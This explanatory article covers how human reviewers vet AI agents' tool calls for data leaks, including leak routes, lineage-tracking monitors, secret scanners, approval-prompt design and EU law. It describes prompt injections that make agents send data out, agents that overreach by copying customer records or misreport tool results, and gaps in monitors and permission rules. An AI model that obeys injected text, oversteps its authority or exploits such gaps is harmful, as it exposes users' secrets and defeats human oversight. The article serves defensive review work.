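# Checking an AI agent's actions for data exfiltration: what the human reviewer is responsible for and can verify

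## What the reviewer is responsible for

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Each action it requests, with its exact arguments, is a tool call. People run these agents on computers that hold private files and passwords, and the software around the agent often pauses so that a person can approve or reject a step. That person has to catch, among other things, data exfiltration, which is the movement of data to a place or person not authorised to have it. Security engineers mostly use the term for theft, but with agents it also has to cover accidents and cases where an agent sends data out on its own initiative because doing so advances the task.

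Take a developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test in a private code repository. The agent can read the whole repository. It can also read a credentials file in the same folder, which holds a database password and a key to a cloud account, and it has internet access because it needs to install packages. Security engineers call strings that grant access, such as passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys, secrets. A secret can leave this machine by quite ordinary routes:

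- **A commit.** The agent saves the credentials file, or a test with the password typed into it, in the repository's history. The commit stays on the machine until someone pushes it to a server. After that everyone with access to the repository can read it, and deleting the line later leaves the old version in the history.
- **A pull request.** The agent proposes its change for merging and pastes an error message into the description, key included. On a public project this amounts to publication.
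- **A message.** The agent emails a colleague or comments on a bug report, and attaches more than the task needed.
- **A web request.** The agent fetches a page, and the address it fetches has the data inside it. The server at the other end can record the address whether or not the page exists.
- **An upload.** The agent sends a crash report to a debugging service, or publishes a software package with the credentials file still in the folder.
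- **A log.** A command prints the password, and the build system stores the output where other people can read it.

Agents also do all of these things routinely as part of normal work, such as when they commit code or fetch documentation. A reviewer can therefore learn very little from the type of action, and needs to look at what it sends out and to whom.

### Attack, error and overreach

Attackers cause some leaks through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, to steer the agent away from the user's request. OWASP (2025), a software security non-profit, drew on more than 100 experts and practitioners to list the most critical risks of agents, and it ranks hijacking of the agent's goal first. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak,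 in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently send data out.

Data can also leak without an adversary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "tool hallucination", in which an agent invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong parameters or misreports what the tool returned. A wrong parameter can cause a leak if, for example, the agent enters the wrong recipient or sets a repository to "public" when the user meant "private".

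An agent can also pursue its task too far. Suppose the failing test needs realistic data, and the agent finds the database password, which nobody mentioned, and copies customer records to a test server. No one attacked the agent, and every command did what it was supposed to do. The OWASP list has a "rogue agents" category for misaligned, concealed or self-directed action, and Microsoft's summary of the list puts agents that drift beyond their intended scope in the same category as agents that an attacker has compromised. Much of the published advice does not cover this case. In the companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) state that their controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. Those controls leave out an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it but pursues the wrong goal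 effectively.

The detail that looks wrong depends on the cause. With an injection, it is often the destination, a server unrelated to the task. An error may send the wrong data to a usual address. When an agent overreaches, the data and the destination can both make sense for the task, even though nobody authorized the transfer.

### Four points of review and three questions

A reviewer approves, rejects or audits the agent's actions, and is usually also the person who set the task. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents which ask their users for approval blur the distinction between user and overseer, so the person who wants the job finished is also responsible for delaying it.

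The reviewer can check the agent's actions at four points, two of which are the approval prompt and the diff. An approval prompt is a request to allow or deny one tool call before it runs, and a refusal there can stop any of the six routes. A diff shows the lines that a proposed code change adds and removes. Reading it before publication can stop a bad commit or pull request, but not a web request that the agent has already made.

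The action log is a record of the agent's tool calls, kept by the software around the agent. The agent does not write it, unlike the self-report, which is the agent's own summary of what it did. The data may already be gone by the time anyone reads the log, and the only remedies then are to cancel the key, ask the recipient to delete the file and tell the people affected. But the log shows the whole sequence of actions, so the reviewer can use it to find cumulative violations, which are breaches visible only when an action is compared with earlier steps. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a credentials file and to write a configuration file, but uploading the configuration file is a leak if the agent has copied credentials into it.

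A secret scanner is a program that searches text for strings that look like secrets and raises an alert when it finds one. Its precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and its recall is the share of real secrets that raise an alert. Both are below 100% in practice, so a person still has to judge each alert, and text that raises no alert may still contain secrets.

At each of these points, the reviewer needs to find out what data is moving, where it is going, and on whose authority, though the wording of these questions varies from point to point.

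| Review point | What data? | To what destination? | On whose authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Which files, variables or text will this call send? | Which server, account or person receives them, and who else can read them there? | Did the user's request call for this transfer, or does it trace back to something the agent read? |
| Diff before publication | Do the added lines contain a secret, a customer record or an internal address? | Who can read the repository once the change is in? | Has someone entitled to publish this material agreed to it? |
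| Action log after the run | What had the agent read before each outgoing call? | Which calls reached outside machines, and did they succeed? | Which approval or standing permission covered each call? |
| Scanner alert | Is the string a real secret, and does it still work? | Has it left the machine already, and where are the copies? | Who owns the secret, and did they allow it to be there? |

Authority is the easiest of these to skip, because a prompt with an "allow" button seems to grant it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* draws trust boundaries between the developer, who gives the agent permissions, and the external content that the agent reads. An instruction on a web page gives the agent no authority, however official it looks. The reviewer's own authority is also limited. A developer can let an agent use her test key, but she probably cannot decide alone that a client's records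 may go to a debugging service in another country, and clicking "allow" does not give her that right. Sometimes the correct response is to deny the prompt for now and ask somebody.

### Who owes what

Reviewers often do not choose the agent, do not design the prompt and do not control how many prompts arrive in an hour. That limits what anyone can reasonably hold them to. A fair version of the job would be to answer the three questions for the item on the screen, to refuse when the answers are not available, and to report a leak as soon as one turns up. The rest has to come from the organisation that deploys the agent and the company that developed it. (A freelancer who installs an agent on her own laptop is reviewer and deployer at once, and has nobody to pass the second job to.)

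Under the principles set out by Bengio and colleagues, developers build the oversight interfaces and the mechanisms that make an agent pause and request human input. They put the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with it, and they present plans and tool choices in a form a reviewer can understand rather than as an opaque list of actions. Deployers choose the kinds of oversight that suit their setting, decide which consequential decisions the software flags to the user, and set the thresholds for stepping in. Whoever controls the agent's environment has to halt the agent and, where necessary, revert its effects. Where one agent hands work to others, the operator of the coordinating layer has to keep oversight coherent across the chain. The principles contain no separate list of duties for the individual reviewer.

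Mitchell and colleagues argue that in practice the burden has fallen on the individual reviewer. They think oversight should be a joint effort. Users get instructions to "audit", "review" and "double-check" from guidelines and interface messages, they write, but the mechanisms for doing so are "virtually absent". They want developers to slow users down deliberately at important moments and to add displays that help them regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They want deployers to train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and keep up their skill in the underlying work. Their position paper draws on earlier research on automation and reports no experiment of its own, but the complaint about missing mechanisms is plausible for a prompt that shows a long shell command and two buttons.

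One reason to help reviewers is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions, even when they are wrong. Approval work encourages this because reviewers see the agent's proposal before forming their own view, and people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it first, a related effect that psychologists call anchoring. Approval fatigue is a separate problem, in which people who have answered many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Even a rested reviewer can show automation bias on the first prompt of the day, so an organisation that cuts the number of prompts should expect less fatigue but has no particular reason to expect reviewers to trust a fluent explanation less.

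Attackers can exploit that trust. The OWASP list includes "human-agent trust exploitation", which Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate with confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. On this view, the reviewer is both a safeguard and a part of the system that needs protecting.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, the European Union's AI Act turns several of these recommendations into legal duties. Article 14 concerns the design of the system and so falls mainly on the provider, the Act's word for whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, through measures in proportion to its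 risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider must supply it in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
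- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two powers work better for failures that can be undone, such as a wrongly rejected job application, than for data exfiltration. Once a password has reached a stranger's server, nobody can reverse the transfer, and pressing the stop button prevents only further transfers.

The European Commission's published text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Appointing an overseer who is untrained or has no authority to stop the work would not satisfy the article. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.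 Deployers must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk within the meaning of the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Neither article requires the reviewer to be free of automation bias. The provider has to enable the reviewer to be aware of it, which is a modest requirement, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the consequences of writing this psychological concept into law and argue that responsibility for dealing with it is divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers.

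These duties do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Concerns about late technical standards led to the postponement, but the new dates are fixed and would not change if the standards were delayed further.

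Most coding agents appear to fall outside both groups. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment and workforce management, credit assessment, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts, but not software development. This is an inference from the list, not an authority's ruling, and IAPP stresses that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, function and context, and on how people actually deploy it. A coding agent could bring its deployer within the high-risk rules if it is also used to rank job applicants. Hobbyists are not deployers under the Act, because its definition, as quoted by the German engineering association VDE, excludes personal non-professional activity. For the typical person approving an agent's tool calls, the law does not at present guarantee the decent working conditions that Articles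 14 and 26 describe.

### The 72-hour notice

Data protection law, by contrast, already applies, however the AI Act classifies the agent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. Article 33 requires the controller to report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. A later report must give reasons for the delay. A processor, meaning a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The host of a cloud-based agent may well be a processor.

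The article covers only personal data, so it applies to a leaked cloud key only if the key exposes information about people. The organisation has to establish whether it does. The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of a leak, which may be when a reviewer recognises it in an action log. A reviewer who spends two days trying to work out alone whether the leak was serious could use up most of that time.

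The notice must describe the nature of the breach, including where possible the categories and approximate numbers of people and records concerned. It must also give a contact point, the likely consequences and the measures taken or proposed. The organisation may supply the information in phases, and it must document every personal data breach, including those it does not have to report. A log of what data left and where it went would supply much of this information, and a report from the agent that caused the leak is a poor substitute for one.

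The 72-hour deadline may change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* reports that the European Commission has proposed 96 hours and a threshold nearer to high-risk breaches. The member states' governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this position also includes the 96-hour deadline and would limit the duty to breaches likely to result in a high risk. Negotiations can begin only once the Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by 24 November, when another law firm, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, published its *Two-Minute Recap* (2026). The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold remain in force until the institutions agree.

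### Does anyone recommend reviewing every action?

Bengio and colleagues base their principle on human oversight on the premise that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. They recommend human decisions at defined points, which the deployer sets according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Monitoring during the run, batch review and AI-assisted oversight cover the remaining actions. The most far-reaching form of AI assistance is the automated reviewer, a model or rule system that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. They also favour "graduated autonomy", under which an agent that has proved reliable is given looser approval requirements. This needs some care for exfiltration, because a thousand uneventful tasks are decent evidence about ordinary errors but weak evidence about what the agent will do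 when it reads a page with hidden instructions.

The same report collects complaints from companies that sell agents about requiring approval for each action. In responses to a consultation by the US standards institute NIST, Perplexity and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. These firms have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does match long-standing warnings from automation researchers.

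Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists sending every action to human review as an "anti-pattern" because it produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends tiered review, in which read-only operations need no human approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Fixed rules should ultimately determine an action's tier, because text that has manipulated the agent could also manipulate a language model that sorts its requests. If no reviewer responds in time, the default is typically to block the action.

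AWS also recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the possible consequences, arranged so that the deciding factors stand out, because review becomes a formality when the prompt shows only the proposed action. However, the reasoning comes from the agent, and both Mitchell and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such accounts did not reflect what had driven the model's behaviour. The AWS guidance does not resolve this problem, so the added reasoning may persuade the reviewer without informing them.

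OWASP comes closest to asking for approval of each action. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, it recommends countering tool misuse with authentication and approval for each action, "least agency", isolated environments and controls on outgoing traffic. To counter the exploitation of human trust, it recommends forced confirmation only for sensitive actions, along with unalterable logs, clear risk indicators and no persuasive language in critical workflows, according to a summary by the security vendor Aikido. Overall, OWASP seems to be asking for specific approval of dangerous actions rather than a prompt before every file the agent opens.

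Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a deployer of certain remote biometric identification systems may not act on any identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. This use is very different from reviewing an agent's actions, because each identification is a single claim that two people can compare with the evidence, while an agent's run may contain hundreds of steps, most of them harmless.

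The sources disagree less than they appear to about data leaving the organisation. AWS puts external communications in its strict tier. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, whose framework Bengio and colleagues cite, names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. Sending a secret to an outsider is among the most irreversible actions an agent can take. All of this guidance supports a human decision before a sensitive transfer and allows a harmless read without one.

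Approval can also come well before the transfer. AWS allows "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later matches go through without a prompt. It allows a grant only if it covers a specific command, parameter shape or resource and can be revoked. A developer who permits uploads to one named test server has approved the destination in advance, whereas permitting all uploads leaves the destination unchecked. Defining the tiers raises a similar problem. Fetching a web page looks like a read, but a rule that classed it as one would let the request through without a prompt even when the address contained the database password.

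## What can be verified from a proposed action

Even an alert reviewer who reads every approval prompt in full will miss some leaks, because the prompt does not contain the evidence that would reveal them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an ordinary office task.

### The invoice example

A user asks an agent to reconcile a batch of supplier invoices and then send the company's outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is permitted to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer could check all three correctly and click "allow", and the auditor would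 still receive the data that the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the requested call and its arguments are enough to reveal it, as when the agent tries to send a file to someone the user has ruled out. Cumulative violations can be detected only from earlier events or the material from which the agent made a file. Sending report.csv to a stranger would have been a local violation, and a prompt that highlighted the address would have exposed it. Because the agent tried to send the file to the auditor instead, highlighting the address does not expose the violation.

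The definition is slightly too strict for this example. A reviewer who opened report.csv would probably see rows of invoices instead of a few totals, and would know something was wrong without the history. But this only works because raw rows and totals look different. If the user had said that nothing from the payroll folder may leave the company, a table of figures copied from that folder could look just like a table from anywhere else, and the reviewer could not tell where it came from by opening the attachment.

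The reviewer also needs to see the original restriction. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting it word for word at the top of the prompt, so that the reviewer does not have to judge from memory. Software can also lose the restriction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. But it re-reads the instruction from the conversation at each check, rather than from a stored rule, so the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for users who need a guarantee, but a rule that blocks a command is poorly suited to "summary totals only", which restricts the content of an email that the agent is allowed to send.

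### Lineage and the three verdicts

To catch the invoice leak, the software must track where report.csv came from. Hossain and colleagues use a monitor, a program outside the agent that records each tool call with its actual arguments, the resources involved and the effects it observed. The monitor builds a graph from these records. Each link in the graph means "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". A file's lineage is its ancestry in this graph.

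The central rule is that a new file inherits the ancestry of every input. If L(z) is the lineage of a file z, and the agent writes a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file's lineage contains at least everything in the lineages of its inputs. The raw invoice rows are therefore in the lineage of report.csv, and would also be in the lineage of a renamed or compressed copy. The rule includes every input, whether or not the agent copied anything from it, so that the monitor never silently drops a sensitive ancestor.

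Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and its history, which in this case is the transfer to the auditor of a file descended from raw invoice rows. It then reaches one of three verdicts, in this order:

- **Unknown**, if the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- **Violation**, if the record is complete and the effect would break the user's restrictions.
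- **Allowed**, in all other cases.

The monitor tests for completeness first, so it cannot return "allowed" when it detects a gap. The version that Hossain and colleagues tested blocked unknown actions as well as violations, which stopped some legitimate work. They suggest that a monitor could instead send unknown cases to a person and state what evidence is missing.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a three-way decision before each tool call, though its third outcome is for actions that are lawful but consequential. The software sends these to a person and records the person's decision alongside the agent's proposal. A reviewer may therefore receive a prompt because the evidence is incomplete or because the stakes are high. The prompt should make the reason clear, since more evidence would help only in the first case.

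The lineage rule is awkward to apply to the invoice example because the totals that the auditor is supposed to receive come from the same raw rows as the leak. Hossain and colleagues therefore judge whether the outgoing file meets "summary totals only" by how it was derived, so the monitor has to know whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

Lineage tracking comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers track evidence through agents, traces the field back to work from 1976. In this field, an authorised exception to the rule is called declassification, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as permitting specified releases of sensitive information. A short program that adds up a column is a good candidate for such an exception because someone can check what it does. A language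 model told to "summarise the invoices" is a worse candidate because its summary may quote a row. The design in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) starts from the strict position that releasing a summary of two records requires authorisation for both.

It is also hard to tell which inputs a language model used to write a file. A model processes its instructions, the files it has read and the replies from its tools as a single stream of text. If the tracker treats all of that text as input to everything the model writes next, every item ends up carrying every label and the labels stop being useful, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as "label explosion". Once the agent had read the raw invoices, even a two-line thank-you note to the auditor would be labeled as derived from them. Tracking smaller pieces of text separately would reduce the problem, but then somebody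 has to decide where one piece ends and the next begins.

Hossain and colleagues say their definitions describe how the monitor is meant to behave, with no formal guarantee for unfamiliar tools, side effects it cannot observe, or ambiguous restrictions. The monitor also missed some violations in their tests.

### When an approval means something

The text of an approval prompt has to come from a component that the agent cannot alter. Hidden instructions that can steer an agent's actions can also steer how it describes them, so a prompt written by the agent may misdescribe the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same precaution for an automated reviewer, a classifier. The software removes the agent's messages from the conversation before the classifier sees it, because they could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved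 the step earlier.

Text from a tool's maker needs similar treatment. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, requires the software around the agent to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A label such as "read-only" may be only the toolmaker's claim. The prompt can still show the agent's reasoning, which AWS recommends, as long as it keeps that reasoning visibly separate from the recorded facts.

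The prompt also has to show the exact arguments. A paraphrase such as "Send the report to the auditor" leaves out the full address and the file name. The Model Context Protocol recommends that software show users a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent malicious or accidental data exfiltration. The protocol does not require this, and it leaves interface design to developers.

The action that runs can differ from the one shown in the approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the arguments the reviewer saw, and have the software check again if those arguments change. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call, including its parameters and a risk assessment, and suspends that part of the agent's work until the approver answers. If the approver says yes, the software runs the saved call. The agent can do other tasks while it waits, so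 a slow, careful review does not delay them.

Finally, the approval should cover only the action on the screen, unless the reviewer knowingly grants more. According to Anthropic, an approval given in conversation in Claude Code's auto mode covers only the action the user named, and the classifier blocks a later action of that kind unless the user made the approval a standing one. The user also has to name what makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not permit a force push, which overwrites a branch's history, because it does not say which branch.

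Other products and settings are less strict. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when they reopened it. They also set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for a tool, but the software approved the creation of an email draft without notifying them. Creating a draft sends nothing, but a user who trusted the setting would have assumed from the lack of a prompt that the agent had done nothing that needed approval. These products are closed-source and change quickly, so the findings describe only their observed behavior in that period and may no longer hold.

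If a prompt meets all of these conditions, an approval establishes that a particular person agreed to a particular call based on the evidence shown. How much the approval indicates that the call is safe depends on which of the facts behind the call that person could check.

### Checks that need only reading

A reviewer can read the recipient of an email and the host of a web request, which is the part of the address that identifies the server. The reviewer also needs to read the rest of the address, because a password or key placed there is often visible. A visible key is reason enough to refuse the call, even if no one knows whether it still works. Links to some diagram and paste services contain the entire document, so posting the link publishes the content. Anthropic has the classifier block such links unless the user named the service.

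The destination of a push to a repository takes a little more effort to check. The command often gives only a nickname for the server, such as "origin", so the reviewer has to look up the full address and then open the repository's page to see whether it is public. The same command with the same files can be routine or a leak, depending on the destination. If the developer from the earlier example pushes the repaired test to her team's private repository, her colleagues get the code they were waiting for, but pushing the same commit to a public repository would let anyone read her employer's private code.

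Anthropic publishes the default rules that the classifier applies to pushes in auto mode. These rules describe how the company wants the classifier to behave, but not how often it succeeds.

| Where the push lands | Default treatment in auto mode |
|---|---|
| The working repository, at an address configured before the session began | Allowed, though the classifier still checks the content |
| A branch of that repository named as a publication target, such as "production" or "gh-pages" | No general permission; the classifier judges each push separately |
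| An address that the agent added or changed during the session | Untrusted; the classifier blocks the change of address unless the user named the new one |
| A repository belonging to a third party | Blocked unless the user named it |
| A repository known to be public | Blocked if the push contains secrets, personal data or confidential material from elsewhere |
| A repository whose visibility is not established | Not blocked for that reason alone; the other rules still apply |

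In its configuration guide, Anthropic allows confidential material in a private repository, but states that making a repository private never makes it acceptable to put secrets or personal data there. For example, the developer's database password does not belong in her team's private repository.

A reviewer can easily have better evidence than the classifier about whether a repository is public. The classifier assumes that a repository is private unless its host and name, or something earlier in the conversation, indicate otherwise. When Claude Code itself sends the request to the classifier, the classifier receives the agent's commands but not their output. The agent might run a command that reports the repository as public, but the classifier would not receive that result. A reviewer can check by opening the repository's page.

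Users can also add a rule meant to force a prompt before every push. But Anthropic warns that such a rule matches only commands that begin with "git push", and git also accepts options between those two words. A reviewer who sees no prompt therefore cannot conclude that the agent has pushed nothing.

### Checks that need a tool or a second record

A reviewer needs a lineage tracker or the action log to establish what a file was derived from. The origin of a single value can be just as hard to trace. In an example from Anthropic, an agent acts on "job abc123", an identifier the user never mentioned. The classifier does not receive the results of tool calls, because they could contain hidden instructions, so it cannot determine whether the agent got the identifier from a query or made it up. A person who sees only the prompt has the same problem, which an action log that includes the results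 would solve.

Scripts are harder to judge than single commands because a prompt to run "python report.py" shows the file's name but not its contents. Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate what the script would do, not just the command that runs it. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses software to scan the agent's code for calls to sensitive tools. If it finds one, it pauses for approval, so the reviewer learns which tools the code is about to use. A list of tools still leaves out any value the code computes as it runs, such as an address it assembles from several parts.

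Some changes don't leak data until they run. Suppose the agent edits a build system's configuration so that the next build passes a password to an outside service. The diff shows the new line, but the password is sent when the build runs, not when the line is committed. The reviewer has to know what the build system does with that line and whether the service already receives the password. For this reason, Anthropic does not treat permission to commit as permission for the later transfer. The user has to name what the change will do when it runs.

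Nobody can tell whether a key still works just by reading it. GitHub, the code-hosting service, checks by sending the key to the company that issued it and testing it against that company's systems, then classes it as active, inactive or unknown. GitHub describes an unknown key as "possibly active", the same caution that Hossain and colleagues apply to an incomplete record. Somebody may have used an inactive key before it stopped working, so GitHub advises the owner to make sure that no unauthorised access has already taken place.

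### What inspection cannot settle

An agent can reveal confidential information without copying any of it, for example by paraphrasing a memo or turning a client's figures into a general remark about the market. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* points out that pattern-matching detectors miss reworded content, and that measures of textual similarity fail on short or restructured output. It proposes using a language model to compare the protected records with the outgoing text. That may well work better, but it gives the reviewer a second opinion rather than proof. A human reviewer might recognise a paraphrase of the memo, but only if they have seen the original.

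Information can also influence an agent's action without appearing in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an agent instructed to use a certain tool if an email mentions the word "urgent". The email affects whether the agent uses the tool, but none of its text is copied into the tool call, so a tracker that follows copied data doesn't detect the influence. Confidential information can leak in the same way. If an agent reads a company's accounts and then books an appointment with an insolvency lawyer, the lawyer's office learns that the company may be insolvent, even if the message contains only a name and a time.

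The reviewer also cannot verify what happens to a file after the agent sends it. The auditor may forward even a correct summary to somebody else or store it on an insecure laptop. Contracts and professional duties may make this less likely, but the approval prompt can show only the first recipient.

The model provider is usually another recipient, though the prompt does not mention it. An agent that relies on a cloud model sends the material it reads to the provider's servers for processing, so the provider may have the raw invoices before the agent asks to email anything. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one accounted for users who want to keep private data from the provider. A reviewer who objects to this transfer has to say so before the agent opens the file.

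A repository's visibility can also change after an approval. A developer may correctly approve a push to a private repository that the owner makes public a month later. GitHub warns that everyone who can visit the site can then see the code, and that anyone can copy, or fork, it. The history and logs of Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds and tests, also become visible to everyone. If the owner makes the repository private again, the existing forks stay public.

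## How secrets are detected, and how many are missed

A secret scanner can do part of the reviewer's job. It can check more text than a person can, and without fatigue, but the share of secrets it misses varies greatly with the material.

### The steps of a check

A check starts with a list of the places where a secret could be. For the developer whose agent is repairing a failing test, it might look like this:

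| Place | How a secret gets there | What to search |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | The agent types a key into the code or a test | The added lines |
| Commit history | One commit adds the key and a later one deletes it | Every commit in the push, as well as the final files |
| Pull request text | The agent pastes in an error message | Title, description and comments |
| Logs | A command prints its settings | The build system's output and the agent's action log |
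| Build outputs | The build inserts a key into the finished program | The files that users download |
| Configuration | A setup guide tells people to paste the key into a settings file | Settings files, including those for the agent's tools |
| Outbound requests | The agent puts the key in an address or a message | The exact arguments, before the call runs |

A scanner attached to a repository covers the files and commits stored there. Somebody has to arrange the other searches separately.

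The scanner first looks for known formats. Many companies issue keys with a distinctive beginning, such as "AKIA" for Amazon's cloud or "ghp_" for GitHub. A rule describes that beginning, the permitted characters and the length as a regular expression, a notation for text patterns. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) gives the example of a rule that finds keys to the email service SendGrid by looking for "SG." followed by groups of 22 and 43 characters. The rule checks only the form, so it also matches strings that SendGrid never issued. Rules of this kind miss passwords that people make up, because those passwords have no set format.

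To catch secrets without a known format, many scanners also measure randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of character i, the sum runs over the distinct characters, and H is in bits per character. The invented string "k7Qz9mXw" has eight different characters, each with a share of 1/8. Each contributes 1/8 × 3 bits, so H is 3. For "aaaaaaaa", H is 0. The word "password" has an H of 2.75 because only the "s" repeats.

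A random string of eight characters has barely more entropy than the most obvious password. Entropy separates longer strings better, since a string of n characters can score at most log₂ n bits, which is 5 bits for 32 characters. It also does not show what a string is for. Software contains many random-looking identifiers and file fingerprints that grant no access but can score as high as a real key.

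The words around a string often show whether it is a secret. A random string after "password =" is more suspicious than one after "checksum =", and "your-key-here" is a placeholder. Some detection rules therefore require a keyword nearby. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge each candidate from a 200-character window of surrounding code. They used SecretBench, a public benchmark drawn from 818 GitHub repositories. Its makers ran 761 regular expressions over the code and got 97,479 candidates, of which people labeled 15,084 as real secrets.

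With a few worked examples in its instructions, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 93% precision and 95% recall. However, half of the 3,000 test strings were real secrets, compared with about 15% of the candidates in SecretBench. If the model had the same error rates on the full benchmark, its precision would drop to roughly 72%.

Next, the software can test whether the key still works, as GitHub does. But according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, 46% of the critical secrets it found have no automatic validity check. Passwords and private keys are typical examples. A team that acts only on confirmed live keys would ignore these. It might also spend time on working keys that give access to nothing important.

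Finally, the scanner blocks the action or raises an alert, and a person judges it. False alarms can look serious. Mishra's own scanner raised ten alerts on four open-source projects, all of them wrong. It rated six as critical, and these came from a documentation template showing where to put a user name and password in a database address. Three were passwords in worked examples, and one was a list of permitted characters. A reviewer who reads the surrounding lines can dismiss a template in seconds, but this is harder when the alert shows only the string and a severity rating.

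The severity rating can also be too low. In Mishra's tests, the specific rule for a key sometimes failed and the general randomness rule caught the string instead. The general rule rated the alert medium, while the specific rule would have rated it high or critical. Someone who works through alerts in order of severity would reach that key late, if at all.

### Push protection on GitHub

GitHub's push protection scans commits during a push and blocks the push if it finds a secret of a supported type. On the command line, GitHub also gives the contributor a web address. The contributor can remove the secret and try again, or open the address and ask to push anyway by choosing one of three reasons: the secret is used only in tests, the string is not a secret, or the secret is real and the contributor will fix it later. The contributor then has three hours to repeat the push.

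A bypass creates a security alert, but GitHub closes it without sending a notification if the contributor says that the string is a false positive or is used only in tests. The person who wants the push to go through can therefore also prevent the notification. "Used in tests" deserves particular care, because a key in a test file may be real. The developer's agent could easily put her working database password there.

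GitHub requires a reason for overriding a block if secret scanning is enabled for the repository. For public repositories without it, a separate protection attached to the user's account is on by default. This protection also blocks supported secrets, but when the user overrides it, GitHub asks for no reason and creates no alert.

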